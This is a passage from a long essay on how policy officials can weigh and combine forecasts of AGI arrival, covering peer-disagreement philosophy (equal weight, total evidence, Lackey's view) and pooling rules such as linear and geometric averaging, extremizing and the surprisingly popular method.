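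The forecasters who updated afterwards instead contributed their views on what such an acceleration would lead to. Lifland and Cotra have thought about this for years, and their opinions count. But they couldn't see the redacted evidence, so they would probably have reacted much the same way if METR's estimate had been wrong. Lackey would point out that they could have rejected the estimate as implausible and didn't. Their acceptance gives it a little support, particularly because the AI Futures Project's own model had made the result look so unlikely.

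The official could learn more from data that didn't come from Anthropic. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence from METR's tests of public models. These are different data, though from the same organisation. In October Google, a separate company, found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which points the other way. A similar assessment inside Google or OpenAI, by people other than METR, would add more information than another dozen forecasters responding to the one at Anthropic.

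### AI systems as forecasters

Officials can now also ask an AI system for a forecast. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The leading ones mostly come from specialised start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A forecast that used to take a team of superforecasters several weeks now takes very little time or money.

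AI progress seems to be an exception. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before it did. Some of the experts he spoke to don't think there is a problem with the forecasts. But if AI systems and people keep making errors in the same direction, an AI system's forecast is a poor check on a human panel's.

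AI forecasts correlate with human ones because AI forecasters learn from text that people wrote, including their AGI forecasts, and then search the same news and reports that human forecasters read. Suppose an AI system is as accurate as the panel of 300 experts that counted as 3.3 independent sources. If its errors were independent of the panel's, adding it would double the total to 6.6. With a correlation of 0.8, the total rises only to 3.7. Running the same system a thousand times doesn't help much, because the runs share almost all of their errors. Systems from different start-ups may also be less independent than they look if they use the same underlying model.

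AI forecasters may become more useful for conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which an official needs answered for planning. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts he consulted expect gradual improvement but still rate the systems below top superforecasters.

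One advantage of an AI system over a human adviser is that an official can test how much a single report changes its forecast. If the model's training ended before November 2026, the official can ask it for a forecast without METR's assessment, then give it the assessment and ask again. People can't forget a report after reading it, so for Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project, we have only their own accounts of how much the assessment mattered.

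## How far to move towards those who disagree

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by a given year, then meets an equally qualified critic who gives it 10%. She could keep her number, adopt his, or settle somewhere in between. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for at least twenty years, and Chen and Worsnip place the answers on a spectrum. At one end are views on which disagreement with a peer always requires you to drop your belief or become much less confident in it. At the other end are the most steadfast views, on which disagreement is never in itself a reason to change your mind.

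### A restaurant bill and the equal weight view

The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007). Five friends finish dinner, agree on a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One is highly confident that each share is $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45. They have done this many times before, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks both should treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

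He says much the same about two weather forecasters with equal records who study the same data, which take some judgement to interpret. One gives a 55% chance of rain and the other 45%. Beforehand, each would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be the one who was wrong. Each also knew that they would both have reasons that seemed convincing. So when one of them finds her own reasons convincing, she learns nothing new about who made the mistake.

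Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns this into a general rule, the equal weight view. When an adviser disagrees with you, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been beforehand if you had supposed that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. If the adviser is your peer, that means 50%. If the adviser is a friend who you knew can't think straight in hot weather, and you disagree on a hot day, it might be 80%.

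Elga's main argument against favouring yourself is that it would let you conclude you are the better judge without good evidence. Suppose you and a friend judge the winners of a long series of two-horse races and never learn the results. Each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 and your friend in about 30, so you would conclude that you are a much better judge. But you have only compared your answers with your friend's, which can't show who is better. In the same way, a forecaster who gave herself a 70% chance of being right in every dispute about AGI could persuade herself that she was better than her critics before any forecast had resolved.

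### Judging a critic on outside grounds

If the weather forecaster reads the data as showing a 55% chance of rain and her colleague says 45%, she can't reasonably conclude from this alone that the colleague made the mistake. Christensen blocks this argument with what philosophers now call the independence principle, which requires judging the other side's reliability on grounds outside the reasoning in dispute. Without such a rule, anyone could dismiss any critic by citing the disagreement itself. A diner whose 17 companions all disagreed with him could conclude that they had all got the sum wrong, even if they were all brilliant at arithmetic.

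A forecaster may say that a critic's late date for AGI doesn't count because he underestimates how quickly AI is improving. If her only evidence that he underestimates it is his late date, she has assumed the point in dispute.

The principle leaves room to discount people on other grounds. Parents tend to overrate their children, so you can doubt a friend who thinks her son is the best violinist in the school, whatever you think of his playing. A harder case is a diner who announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Christensen explains that we can discount his answer because checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he probably hasn't done that check. We can see this without relying on our own sum. Similarly, if someone gives AGI a higher chance of arriving by 2030 than by 2035, an official can discount both numbers without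 knowing anything about AI.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that a strict version of the rule throws away good evidence. He describes a classmate who seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar. Over the following weeks you often disagree, and his arguments strike you as flimsy and his replies as evasive. By the end of the semester you no longer regard him as a peer. Your only evidence against him comes from the disputes themselves, so under the strict rule you would have to ignore it. But if his arguments really were flimsy, you have learned something about his judgement. Kelly admits that it may be hard to tell whether the classmate's arguments were flimsy or you were too committed to your own view to see their merits.

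That admission matters more in the AGI debate than in most seminars, because people have spent years defending their positions in public. An observer with no position to defend can better judge whose replies were evasive.

### Whether the original reasoning still counts

Kelly's own theory is the total evidence view. He imagines two peers with the same evidence about a hypothesis. One gives it a probability of 20%, which is what the evidence supports, and the other gives it 80% after badly misreading the evidence. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly agrees that both should move, but finds it implausible that they should move equally far. After they compare notes, they have their original evidence plus two new facts about what each of them concluded. He sees no reason why the new facts should override the original evidence.

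The problem gets worse when people agree. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but one person misjudges it as 70% and the other as 90%. Under the equal weight view, they should settle on 80% after comparing estimates, and it is then reasonable for both to believe that. Kelly thinks this makes rational belief too easy to achieve. Two AGI enthusiasts, or two sceptics, could turn two bad estimates into a reasonable one just by averaging them.

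Kelly (2006) had earlier defended a more steadfast position, which Elga calls the right-reasons view: someone who has read the evidence correctly may stick to their conclusion, and the peer who misread it should move. Kelly later gave this up, and he explains why with the example of a mathematician who has a sound proof of a famous conjecture. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently says that it is unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain. If the whole profession's disagreement should lower her confidence, then the first colleague's should already have lowered it a little.

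On the total evidence view, both the original evidence and peers' opinions count, in proportions that vary from case to case. Strong evidence, such as a sound proof, can outweigh a peer's mistaken opinion, but opinions matter more when the evidence is weak. As more independent peers weigh in, the view comes to recommend practically the same thing as the equal weight view.

The obvious objection to Kelly's advice is that nobody can follow it, since people who have misread the evidence feel just as sure as people who haven't. Kelly replies that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is usually better justified in thinking so than someone who only seems to recognise it, even if the two feel the same. This is persuasive for a proof but much less so for AGI, where none of the evidence is nearly as conclusive and informed people such as Erdil and Barnett drew opposite conclusions from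 the same progress. By Kelly's own account, other people's opinions count for more when the evidence is less conclusive, which brings his advice for AGI forecasters close to Elga's.

### When confidence justifies standing firm

Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance* that how much a disagreement matters depends on how confident you were, how well justified that confidence was, and what you know about your own condition. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, illustrates this with a restaurant where you have been eating for 15 years. A friend insists that it is on a different street from the one you remember. You know that you are sober, rested and not on any mind-altering medication, but you know less about your friend's condition. You can therefore reasonably conclude that something has gone wrong with your friend and not change your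 mind at all.

Besong objects that this can permit dogmatism. In his example, Keith sees a man he recognises as his student Tom Grabit steal a library book, and the man runs when Keith calls out Tom's name. A colleague then tells Keith that Tom had planned to be thousands of miles away that day, and that Tom has an identical twin. Because Keith was justifiably very confident and knows more about his own state of mind than about his colleague's, Lackey's view, at least as Besong reads it, would let him stay just as sure that the thief was Tom, when he obviously should be less sure.

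Christensen describes a case in which you start out even more confident but should still become much less so. Your friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and each ticket's number is the sum of three six-digit numbers printed on it. You add hers up in your head, compare the sum with the winning number in the newspaper, and see no match. Then your friend does the sum and says that she has won. You were more than 99.9999% sure that she hadn't, but you should now be far less sure. Your confidence came mostly from the general odds, which she knew too, and you disagree only because one of you has added wrongly.

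Some AGI sceptics are in a similar position. A sceptic might give AGI a 10% probability mainly because enormous changes are rare, while a peer who agrees that they are rare still gives it 60% because of particular evidence. In that case, the sceptic's confidence that such changes are rare is a poor reason to stay at 10%. The comparison fails if the two disagree about how rare such changes are, as many sceptics and believers do.

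Lackey's view therefore gives AGI forecasters little justification for keeping their estimates when others disagree. A credence of 60% isn't high confidence either way. The critic is 90% confident that AGI won't arrive by the given year, but nobody in this field has a track record nearly good enough for that confidence to resemble knowing where a familiar restaurant is.

### Whether the evidence permits only one answer

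All of this assumes that when two peers disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake. Kelly describes a case in which that seems false. Two people have the same evidence, and one has a credence of 70% while the other's is slightly lower. Each thinks the other's credence is perfectly reasonable, so neither has an obvious reason to change their own when they meet. Kelly argues that defenders of the equal weight view can say they should change only by claiming that such a case is impossible, because any body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any given claim. Philosophers call this claim about evidence the uniqueness thesis, and people who reject it are called permissivists.

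Uniqueness is a very strong claim. Many Bayesians, who model beliefs as probabilities that evidence updates, allow any starting probabilities that are consistent with one another. Even Bayesians who set stricter limits rarely think only one set of starting probabilities is rational. Kelly believes Uniqueness is false, but grants it for the sake of argument in his main case against the equal weight view.

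Christensen finds uniqueness attractive and thinks permissivism has an ugly side. For example, two doctors study the same patient. One puts 65% on diagnosis A and 35% on diagnosis B, and the other does the reverse, because they give different weights to how simple each theory is and how well it fits the data. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. It seems wrong for the first doctor to order it while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's numbers just as well as her own.

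He adds that disagreement can matter even if several answers are permissible, because the further apart two opinions are, the more likely that at least one is outside the reasonable range.

Ana and Ben, the advisers who read the evidence identically but started at 11% and 2%, might both be within that range. If so, their final credences of 60% and 20% are both reasonable. But a ministry that acted on Ana's 60% while admitting that Ben's 20% was equally well supported would be in the first doctor's position. Even if permissivism allows both advisers to keep their credences, it gives the ministry no way to choose between them.

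### A view that recommends doubting itself

Another problem with the equal weight view is that it applies to itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes it. Someone who does would have to become less confident in it on meeting a peer who doesn't.

Suppose our forecaster is certain of the equal weight view, then meets a philosopher she regards as a peer, who is certain that people should never move. Following the equal weight view, she now gives each view 50%. Then she meets the AGI critic. She should move to 35% under the equal weight view and stay at 60% under the philosopher's. If she hedges between them, she ends up at about 48%, which is wrong under both views. Applying the equal weight view to her disagreement with the philosopher has led her to violate it in her disagreement with the critic.

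Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes any view on which you should move towards those who disagree with you on every subject. He instead recommends a partly conciliatory view, on which you should do so on many subjects but not on how to respond to disagreement itself. There is a decent reason for this exemption, though it looks suspiciously convenient because it protects the view from the same objection. If a rule for responding to disagreement could require you to adopt a rival rule, it would sometimes require two incompatible responses, so any such rule needs an exemption of this kind to be consistent.

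Christensen seems less sure. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he would be significantly more confident in conciliation if every excellent epistemologist endorsed it, but he is probably still a bit more confident in it than his view implies he should be.

None of this does much damage in practice. The forecaster and her critic disagree about AI, and Elga's exemption doesn't touch that.

### Disputes in which everything is connected

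If peers who disagree have to meet halfway, it seems that nobody should keep a firm opinion on anything controversial, since thoughtful, well-informed people always disagree about it. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. He answers that in real controversies, the people on the other side often don't count as your peers.

Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann thinks Beth is clever, honest and well informed. But they have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be the one who is wrong. By Elga's definition, Beth isn't her peer on this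 question, and the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to meet her halfway.

By comparison, in a dispute over 5,243,324 × 922, you can judge whether a friend is good at multiplication from her training and past results without having an opinion about the answer, and none of your other beliefs depend on that answer.

Beth could object that Ann is taking her own views on souls and rights for granted, and that they should treat all these questions as one dispute. Ann would then have to assess Beth's judgement without relying on her views on any of them. Elga replies that once Ann has set all of those views aside, there is no longer any fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgement. Similarly, he argues, you can say what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you disregarded the tabloids, but not if you disregarded the existence of the Earth, because too many of your other beliefs depend on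 it.

Ann might know that Beth is good at mathematics and a perceptive film critic, but that would help only if Ann could say whether such people also tend to be right about ethics. Her opinion about that belongs to the cluster too, so the equal weight view doesn't settle whether Ann should move or stay where she is in the larger dispute.

Elga limits this. If two people share most of their outlook and differ only on abortion and a few closely related questions, they may well be peers, or nearly so, and should give each other's opinions a lot of weight. He thinks his view requires much more deference than most people show.

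Kelly also objects that whether Ann has to suspend judgement would then depend on the order in which she learns things, which can't be right. Suppose Ann first discovers everything on which she and Beth disagree, decides that Beth isn't a peer, and later finds that they agree on many other moral questions. She doesn't have to suspend judgement. Now suppose she discovers the agreements first and accepts Beth as a peer because of them. When the disagreements emerge, by Elga's argument about the horse races, she can't demote Beth because of them. She therefore has to suspend judgement, although she knows exactly the same things as in the first case. A forecaster can avoid the problem by listing everything on which she and a critic agree and disagree before deciding how far to trust him.

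### How tangled the AGI dispute is

Views about AGI often come in bundles. People who think scaling up existing methods will be enough to reach AGI usually also expect AI to get past the bottlenecks in research and the economy to adopt it quickly. People who expect AGI to need new ideas are more likely to think that the hard parts of research will still need people, and that companies will take decades to change how they work. Field's survey of researchers found two similar clusters, though they were more about control and danger than speed.

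If the forecaster thinks her critic is wrong about scaling, bottlenecks and adoption, she can use Ann's reasoning to conclude that he is probably wrong about the date too. He can conclude the same about her. Elga even says that if someone has been wrong often enough on related questions, their disagreement should make you *more* confident. Each camp could then treat the other's objections as evidence that it is right.

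Elga acknowledges that his advice amounts to deferring most to people who already agree with you on related matters, and adds that you should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. But people who agree with you are the most likely to share your mistakes, so a camp that follows this advice may never discover an error that all its members make.

The AGI dispute, at least about dates, involves far fewer related disagreements than Ann and Beth's. The sceptics and worried experts in the eight-week collaboration agreed on much of the surrounding questions, and so did Kokotajlo and Erdil.

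People can also hold one view in a bundle without holding the others. As the economists' growth forecasts showed, they can expect modest economic effects even from rapid progress. Slow adoption is also weak evidence about when AGI will be feasible, so the forecaster should set aside her critic's views on adoption when she judges whether he is a peer on that question, even if she thinks those views are hopeless.

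This makes the AGI dispute more like Elga's milder case, in which two people share most of their outlook and should give each other's views a lot of weight. The dispute about catastrophe is closer to the one between Ann and Beth, because the two sides disagree about what counts as good judgement on the subject.

### Whether scores can be neutral ground

Unlike Ann and Beth, forecasters can write down predictions, agree on how to score them, and see who did better. Christensen's weather forecasters know they are peers because they can compare their scores. If the AGI forecaster and her critic did equally well on last year's questions, each seems to have a reason independent of their dispute to treat the other as a peer.

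Elga's remark about mathematics and film criticism applies here too. A forecasting score is neutral, but people can disagree about what it shows. A forecaster who thinks benchmarks are the best guide to AGI will take her good score on benchmark questions as a reason to trust her AGI date, but a critic who shares Erdil's old doubts about benchmarks won't. They disagree partly about whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting AGI.

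Still, both direct tests described earlier found no link between how well people forecast over a few years and what they believed about the long run. So a forecaster and a critic who expects AGI later can't use their records on benchmarks to dismiss each other. If the critic has also seen the same evidence and had similar training, the forecaster has several outside reasons to think he is about as likely to be right as she is, and none to think otherwise. This doesn't prove that they are peers, but it is much more than Ann has, and I think it is enough to require the forecaster to move substantially towards the critic's view.

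The scores are more useful if the forecaster and the critic break their forecasts into parts. Elga allows that you can count someone as a peer on one question but not another. Here is one way they might have arrived at their numbers.

| | Forecaster | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates its AI research by the end of 2028 | 80% | 20% |
| AGI by the given year if that happens | 70% | 30% |
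| AGI by the given year if it doesn't | 20% | 5% |
| AGI by the given year | 60% | 10% |

The top row is about the next two years and resembles questions on which people already have accuracy scores. Suppose the forecaster and the critic have scored equally well on such questions, so each accepts the other as a peer on that row and moves to 50%. They keep their own answers to the next two rows, because they have no neutral way to rate each other there. The forecaster's chance of AGI is now 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, and the critic's is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. The gap between them has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 27.5, although neither has changed their view of what automated research would lead to.

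### What each theory tells the forecaster and the official

The official's problem differs from the forecaster's because the official has no view of their own. In the table, the official has only the two forecasts to go on and no reason to trust one person more than the other.

| View | Forecaster at 60% who meets the critic at 10% | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight, with neutral grounds for counting the other side as a peer | 35% | 35% |
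| Equal weight, with no such grounds | No verdict | No verdict |
| Total evidence | Between 35% and 60% if she read the evidence correctly, between 10% and 35% if he did | 35% |
| Right reasons | 60% if she read the evidence correctly, 10% if he did | No advice |
| Lackey's view | Probably a large move, since 60% isn't high confidence | No belief to stand firm on |
| Permissivism, if both forecasts are reasonable | May stay at 60% | No advice on whose number to use |

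The theories have very different implications for the forecaster. She can't apply the right-reasons view because she can't be sure who has read the evidence correctly. The total evidence view gives her only a wide range, but it should move her most of the way from 60% to 35%, because the evidence about AGI is weak compared with a proof. The equal weight view moves her to 35% if she accepts the critic as a peer on the whole question, or to 45% if she accepts him as a peer only on the part where they both have scores. I expect a careful forecaster to end up between 35% and 45%. To justify staying at 60%, she would need a reason to distrust the critic that doesn't depend on his forecast, or confidence that both numbers are reasonable.

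Elga applies the same rule to how much she should trust her earlier self. If she gave AGI 30% in the spring and now gives it 60% on much the same evidence, she should ask which self she would expect to be right if she set aside her reasoning on this question. If most of her other views about AI haven't changed, her earlier self is nearly a peer, and she should lower her estimate towards 30%. If she has since changed her mind about how AI works in general, she should lower it much less.

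Kelly's view and the equal weight view, the two main rivals, lead to the same answer for the official. Kelly considers an outsider who can't examine the evidence and knows only that one well-informed person says 20% and another says 80%. He thinks 50% is at least as reasonable as any other answer, and the equal weight view also implies 50%. Outsiders can't take into account the quality of reasoning they have no access to. So an official can act sensibly without deciding which view of peer disagreement is right.

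An official who spends an afternoon reading the evidence gains a little access to it, so the theories could start to diverge, but they won't diverge by much. The equal weight view weights the official's reading by its chance of being right when specialists disagree with it, which is small. On Kelly's view, recognising what evidence supports takes relevant competence, which the official has only begun to acquire.

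The official also has an advantage over both forecasters, because someone who has never taken sides on scaling or bottlenecks can judge the two camps on grounds independent of that dispute. But this advantage is easy to lose, since a labour ministry official who is convinced that employers always adopt technology slowly will probably find the critic more sensible, and may start trusting him on chips and algorithms too.

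Sometimes the official knows something that an adviser doesn't. Elga distinguishes two ways of deferring to such an adviser. If you treat someone as an *expert*, you adopt their probability as it stands. If you treat them as a *guru*, you adopt the probability they would have if they also knew what you know. Suppose the official knows that new data centres in the country will have to wait seven years for a grid connection, and the forecaster has assumed two. The official should tell her about the seven years and ask for a new number, rather than adopt her 60% or guess how much to take off it. If she says 50%, the official should use that. If she stays at 60% because she expects the companies to build elsewhere, the official should use 60%, even though the delay looked important from inside the ministry.

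## Combining the forecasts into one

An official who trusts two advisers equally, and knows nothing else, can take the midpoint of their forecasts. With three communities, different ways of pooling the forecasts can give very different answers. The three invented forecasts from the discussion of bias can serve as an example, assuming the official has converted them to one definition of AGI and one date, the end of 2035. Company staff give AGI a 60% chance by then, academics 20% and superforecasters 10%. These are equivalent to odds of 1.5 to 1, 0.25 to 1 and 0.11 to 1.

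| Rule | What the official does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | Averages the three probabilities | 30% |
| Geometric pooling | Multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root | 26% |
| Median | Takes the middle forecast | 20% |
| Multiplicative pooling | Multiplies the three odds | 4% |

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the right rule for combining forecasts depends on what the combined forecast is for and on whether the forecasters drew on the same information.

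### Averaging the probabilities

Linear pooling gives each forecast a weight, with the weights adding up to one:

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a situation in which averaging the probabilities is exactly right. Suppose one community understands AI well, the other two add nothing to what it knows, and the official can't tell which community it is. The right forecast is then equally likely to be 60%, 20% or 10%, so the official should use their average, 30%. This fairly describes much of the AGI dispute, where people disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up and the official can't tell who is right.

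Dietrich and List defend linear pooling as a fair way to represent a group, but not as a good way to use the group's evidence. One problem is that the same evidence can give different results depending on whether it arrives before or after pooling. Suppose a report doubles everyone's odds of AGI. If the official has already pooled the forecasts and doubles the odds of the pooled figure, 30% becomes 46%. If the communities first revise their own forecasts, to 75%, 33% and 18%, the average is 42%.

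Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Updating on the Credences of Others* that the order in which an official hears advisers can also affect the result. An official who hears forecasts of 60% and 20%, averages them to 40%, then averages that with a third forecast of 10% ends up at 25%. Hearing the same forecasts in reverse order leads to 37.5%. Writing down all the forecasts and averaging them once avoids this problem.

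### Averaging the odds

Geometric pooling multiplies the odds and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of forecasts. Here the product is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.111 = 0.042, its cube root is 0.35, and odds of 0.35 to 1 are a probability of 26%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so some people call this averaging log odds.)

With this rule, the combined forecast is the same whether the report arrives before or after pooling, because doubling each of the three odds doubles their geometric mean. Dietrich and List therefore recommend the rule when people have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it.

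Its main weakness is sensitivity to extreme forecasts. If the superforecasters had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the average would have fallen only from 30% to 27%, but the geometric figure would have dropped from 26% to 7%. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric figure zero. This sensitivity would be reasonable if the superforecasters had strong evidence for such a low number, but the very small probabilities people give can change enormously with the format of the question.

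A commenter under the forum post gives an example of the opposite danger. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. Another commenter replies with a case where the tenth person is the only one who has looked up the answer. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to choose a rule for combining them.

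On questions that have resolved, the average often does worse than the median. Commenters under the post report that the median and the geometric mean both beat the average on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) likewise found that the median generally outperformed the average in a sample from forecasting tournaments. But with only three communities, the median is the academics' forecast, so it would stay at 20% even if the company staff's forecast rose to 99%.

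### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose a rule that can give an answer outside the range of the forecasts. For two people with probabilities *p* and *q*, it is

pooled probability = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

This is the same as multiplying their odds. For the three communities, the product is 0.042 to 1, or a probability of 4%, which is lower than any of their forecasts.

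A combined forecast can reasonably be lower than every forecast that went into it. Suppose each community began at 50% on AGI arriving by 2035 and then collected evidence that nobody else has. The superforecasters moved to 10%, so their evidence must have been nine times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then as if it does. The academics' evidence was four times as likely if it doesn't, and the company staff's was 1.5 times as likely if it does. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply 9 by 4 and divide by 1.5, giving odds of 24 to 1 against, or about 4%. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when people who agree end up more confident together than any of them was alone.

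Both assumptions fail for AGI. The communities read many of the same benchmark results and METR reports, so multiplying their odds counts that evidence up to three times. For example, if the superforecasters already had all the academics' evidence, the official should leave the academics out and multiply 1.5 by 0.111, which gives odds of about 0.167, or a probability of 14%.

50% is not an obvious starting point either. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. A friend who reports an 80% chance of sun has learned nothing about that day. They correct for this by measuring each forecast against the shared starting point. An official who starts at the same point as the three communities would multiply the communities' odds together and divide by the square of the starting odds.

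| Shared starting probability | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 30% | 18% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 5% | 94% |

If all three communities started with a 5% probability of AGI by 2035, each has since found evidence *for* it, and the combined evidence would be overwhelming. But nobody knows their starting probabilities, which may have differed, so the rule can produce almost any answer for AGI.

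This method can still be useful. The abstract of *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) states that laypeople can sometimes use it to resolve expert disagreements. An official could reasonably try it with a chip analyst and a labour economist who had agreed on a starting figure and then studied different things.

### Counting one community four times

Suppose the official invites four people from AI companies, one academic and one superforecaster, and all four company people say 60%. The simple average rises from 30% to 45%, although the three extra company advisers have added little information. The geometric figure rises from 26% to 42%. The median is distorted most, rising from 20% to 60%.

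The official should pool the forecasts within each community first, then pool the results across communities. People in the same community tend to share errors, so extra members add little information. The number of forecasters from each community also depends on who accepts the invitation, which has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. Pooling in two stages makes the official choose each community's weight openly instead of letting turnout determine it.

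The median forecast is a sensible choice within a community, because members share much of their evidence and the median limits the effect of anyone who misread the question.

Equal weights for the communities can give the company group slightly too little weight, because four company advisers tell the official more than one would. Suppose all six people are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a community and 0.2 between communities. The weights that minimise the expected squared error then give the company group about 1.9 times the weight of each of the others, rather than four times, and the weighted average is 37%. If all three figures summarise large panels, equal weights are about right.

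The average also depends on how the communities are divided. Splitting the academics into computer scientists and economists, both at 20%, lowers it to 27.5%. Merging the academics and superforecasters into one group at 15% raises it to 37.5%. The official should group people whose errors are likely to be correlated, and do so before seeing any forecasts. Professional labels are a poor guide, since LEAP's computer scientists and economists gave much the same answers.

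### Pushing the pooled forecast outwards

Extremizing means pooling the forecasts and then moving the result away from 50%. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the geometric odds of 0.35 become 0.20, a probability of 17%. With a power of three they become 0.042, the same result as multiplicative pooling. Extremizing is therefore a compromise between averaging the evidence and adding it up.

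Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should give a 2/3 chance that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3, but if they saw separate flips, it should be 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so whoever combines them has to know how much of the forecasters' information overlaps.

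There is good evidence for extremizing in forecasting tournaments. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a method of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it beat several widely used rules for combining forecasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes geometric pooling followed by extremizing as state of the art.

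Later work on the same series of tournaments helps explain the gain. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, separated forecasting errors into bias, noise and missing information. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and extract more information. When people disagree because they know different things, averaging their forecasts treats what each of them knows as if it were noise.

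But those forecasters answered questions about world events, and the 2022 analysis used only questions that were open for 180 days or less. Organisers could check the answers and use them to tune their methods, which they can't yet do for AGI forecasts.

Shared information is the bigger problem. In Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model, when each forecaster knows a small part of the relevant information, the typical power is roughly the effective number of sources. This number is calculated from the share of information that any two forecasters have in common, instead of the correlation of their errors. Their model uses a scale slightly different from log odds, so the power is approximate here. For three communities with no information in common, the power is three. If they share half their information, it is 1.5, and if they share 80%, it is 1.15, which would move the official's estimate only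 from 26% to 23%.

Even the direction of the push is uncertain. That model starts from a probability of one half, so it pushes pooled forecasts towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the push more generally, as away from whatever the forecasters believed before seeing any evidence. If the communities started at 10%, a power of 1.5 would raise the pooled forecast from 26% to 38% instead of lowering it to 17%. An official who knows neither the overlap nor the starting point should not adjust the pooled forecast.

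### Asking people to predict each other's answers

Some methods try to get around overlap by asking each person a second question. The best known is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Dražen Prelec and two colleagues proposed in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Everyone answers a question and predicts how other people will answer. The organiser then picks the answer that more people gave than the group predicted.

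A standard example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and it wins even if most people voted yes. *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (2026) cites several later papers in this line of work, including one on using such predictions to find hidden experts in a crowd.

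It is unclear whether anyone has tried the rule on AGI dates. Some surveys have come close, but LEAP's question about 2030 covered only the predicted vote, and AI Impacts' question about disagreement with the typical researcher is too vague for the calculation. If LEAP also asked for people's own probabilities, as titotal has suggested for other reasons, anyone could apply the rule to the answers.

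The result would be hard to interpret, though. Suppose 30 of 100 researchers expect AGI by 2035, and the group had guessed that only 15 would. "Yes" is surprisingly popular, which might mean that the 30 know something, or that many of them changed their minds last month and their colleagues haven't heard yet. The rule works best on questions like state capitals, where some people know the answer and know that others are likely to get it wrong, but nobody knows the date of AGI in that way.

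### Pooling whole timelines

A ministry may also need forecasts for years other than 2035. Here is one way the three communities might spread their probability over time.

| | By 2035 | 2036–2045 | 2046–2055 | 2056–2065 | Later or never | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | 60% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 2034 |
| Academics | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 25% | 2057 |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 10% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 2060 |
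| Average of the probabilities | 30% | 10% | 12% | 23% | 25% | 2054 |

(The median years assume that each community spreads its probability evenly within a period, starting in January 2027.)

The averaged timeline has two peaks, one before 2036 and another after 2055. Its median, 2054, falls between them, in a decade when no community puts the chance of AGI arriving above 15%. An official who planned for AGI in 2054 would be preparing for a date that every community considers unlikely. Real survey answers can also split into two groups. When Adamczewski plotted researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation of labour by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

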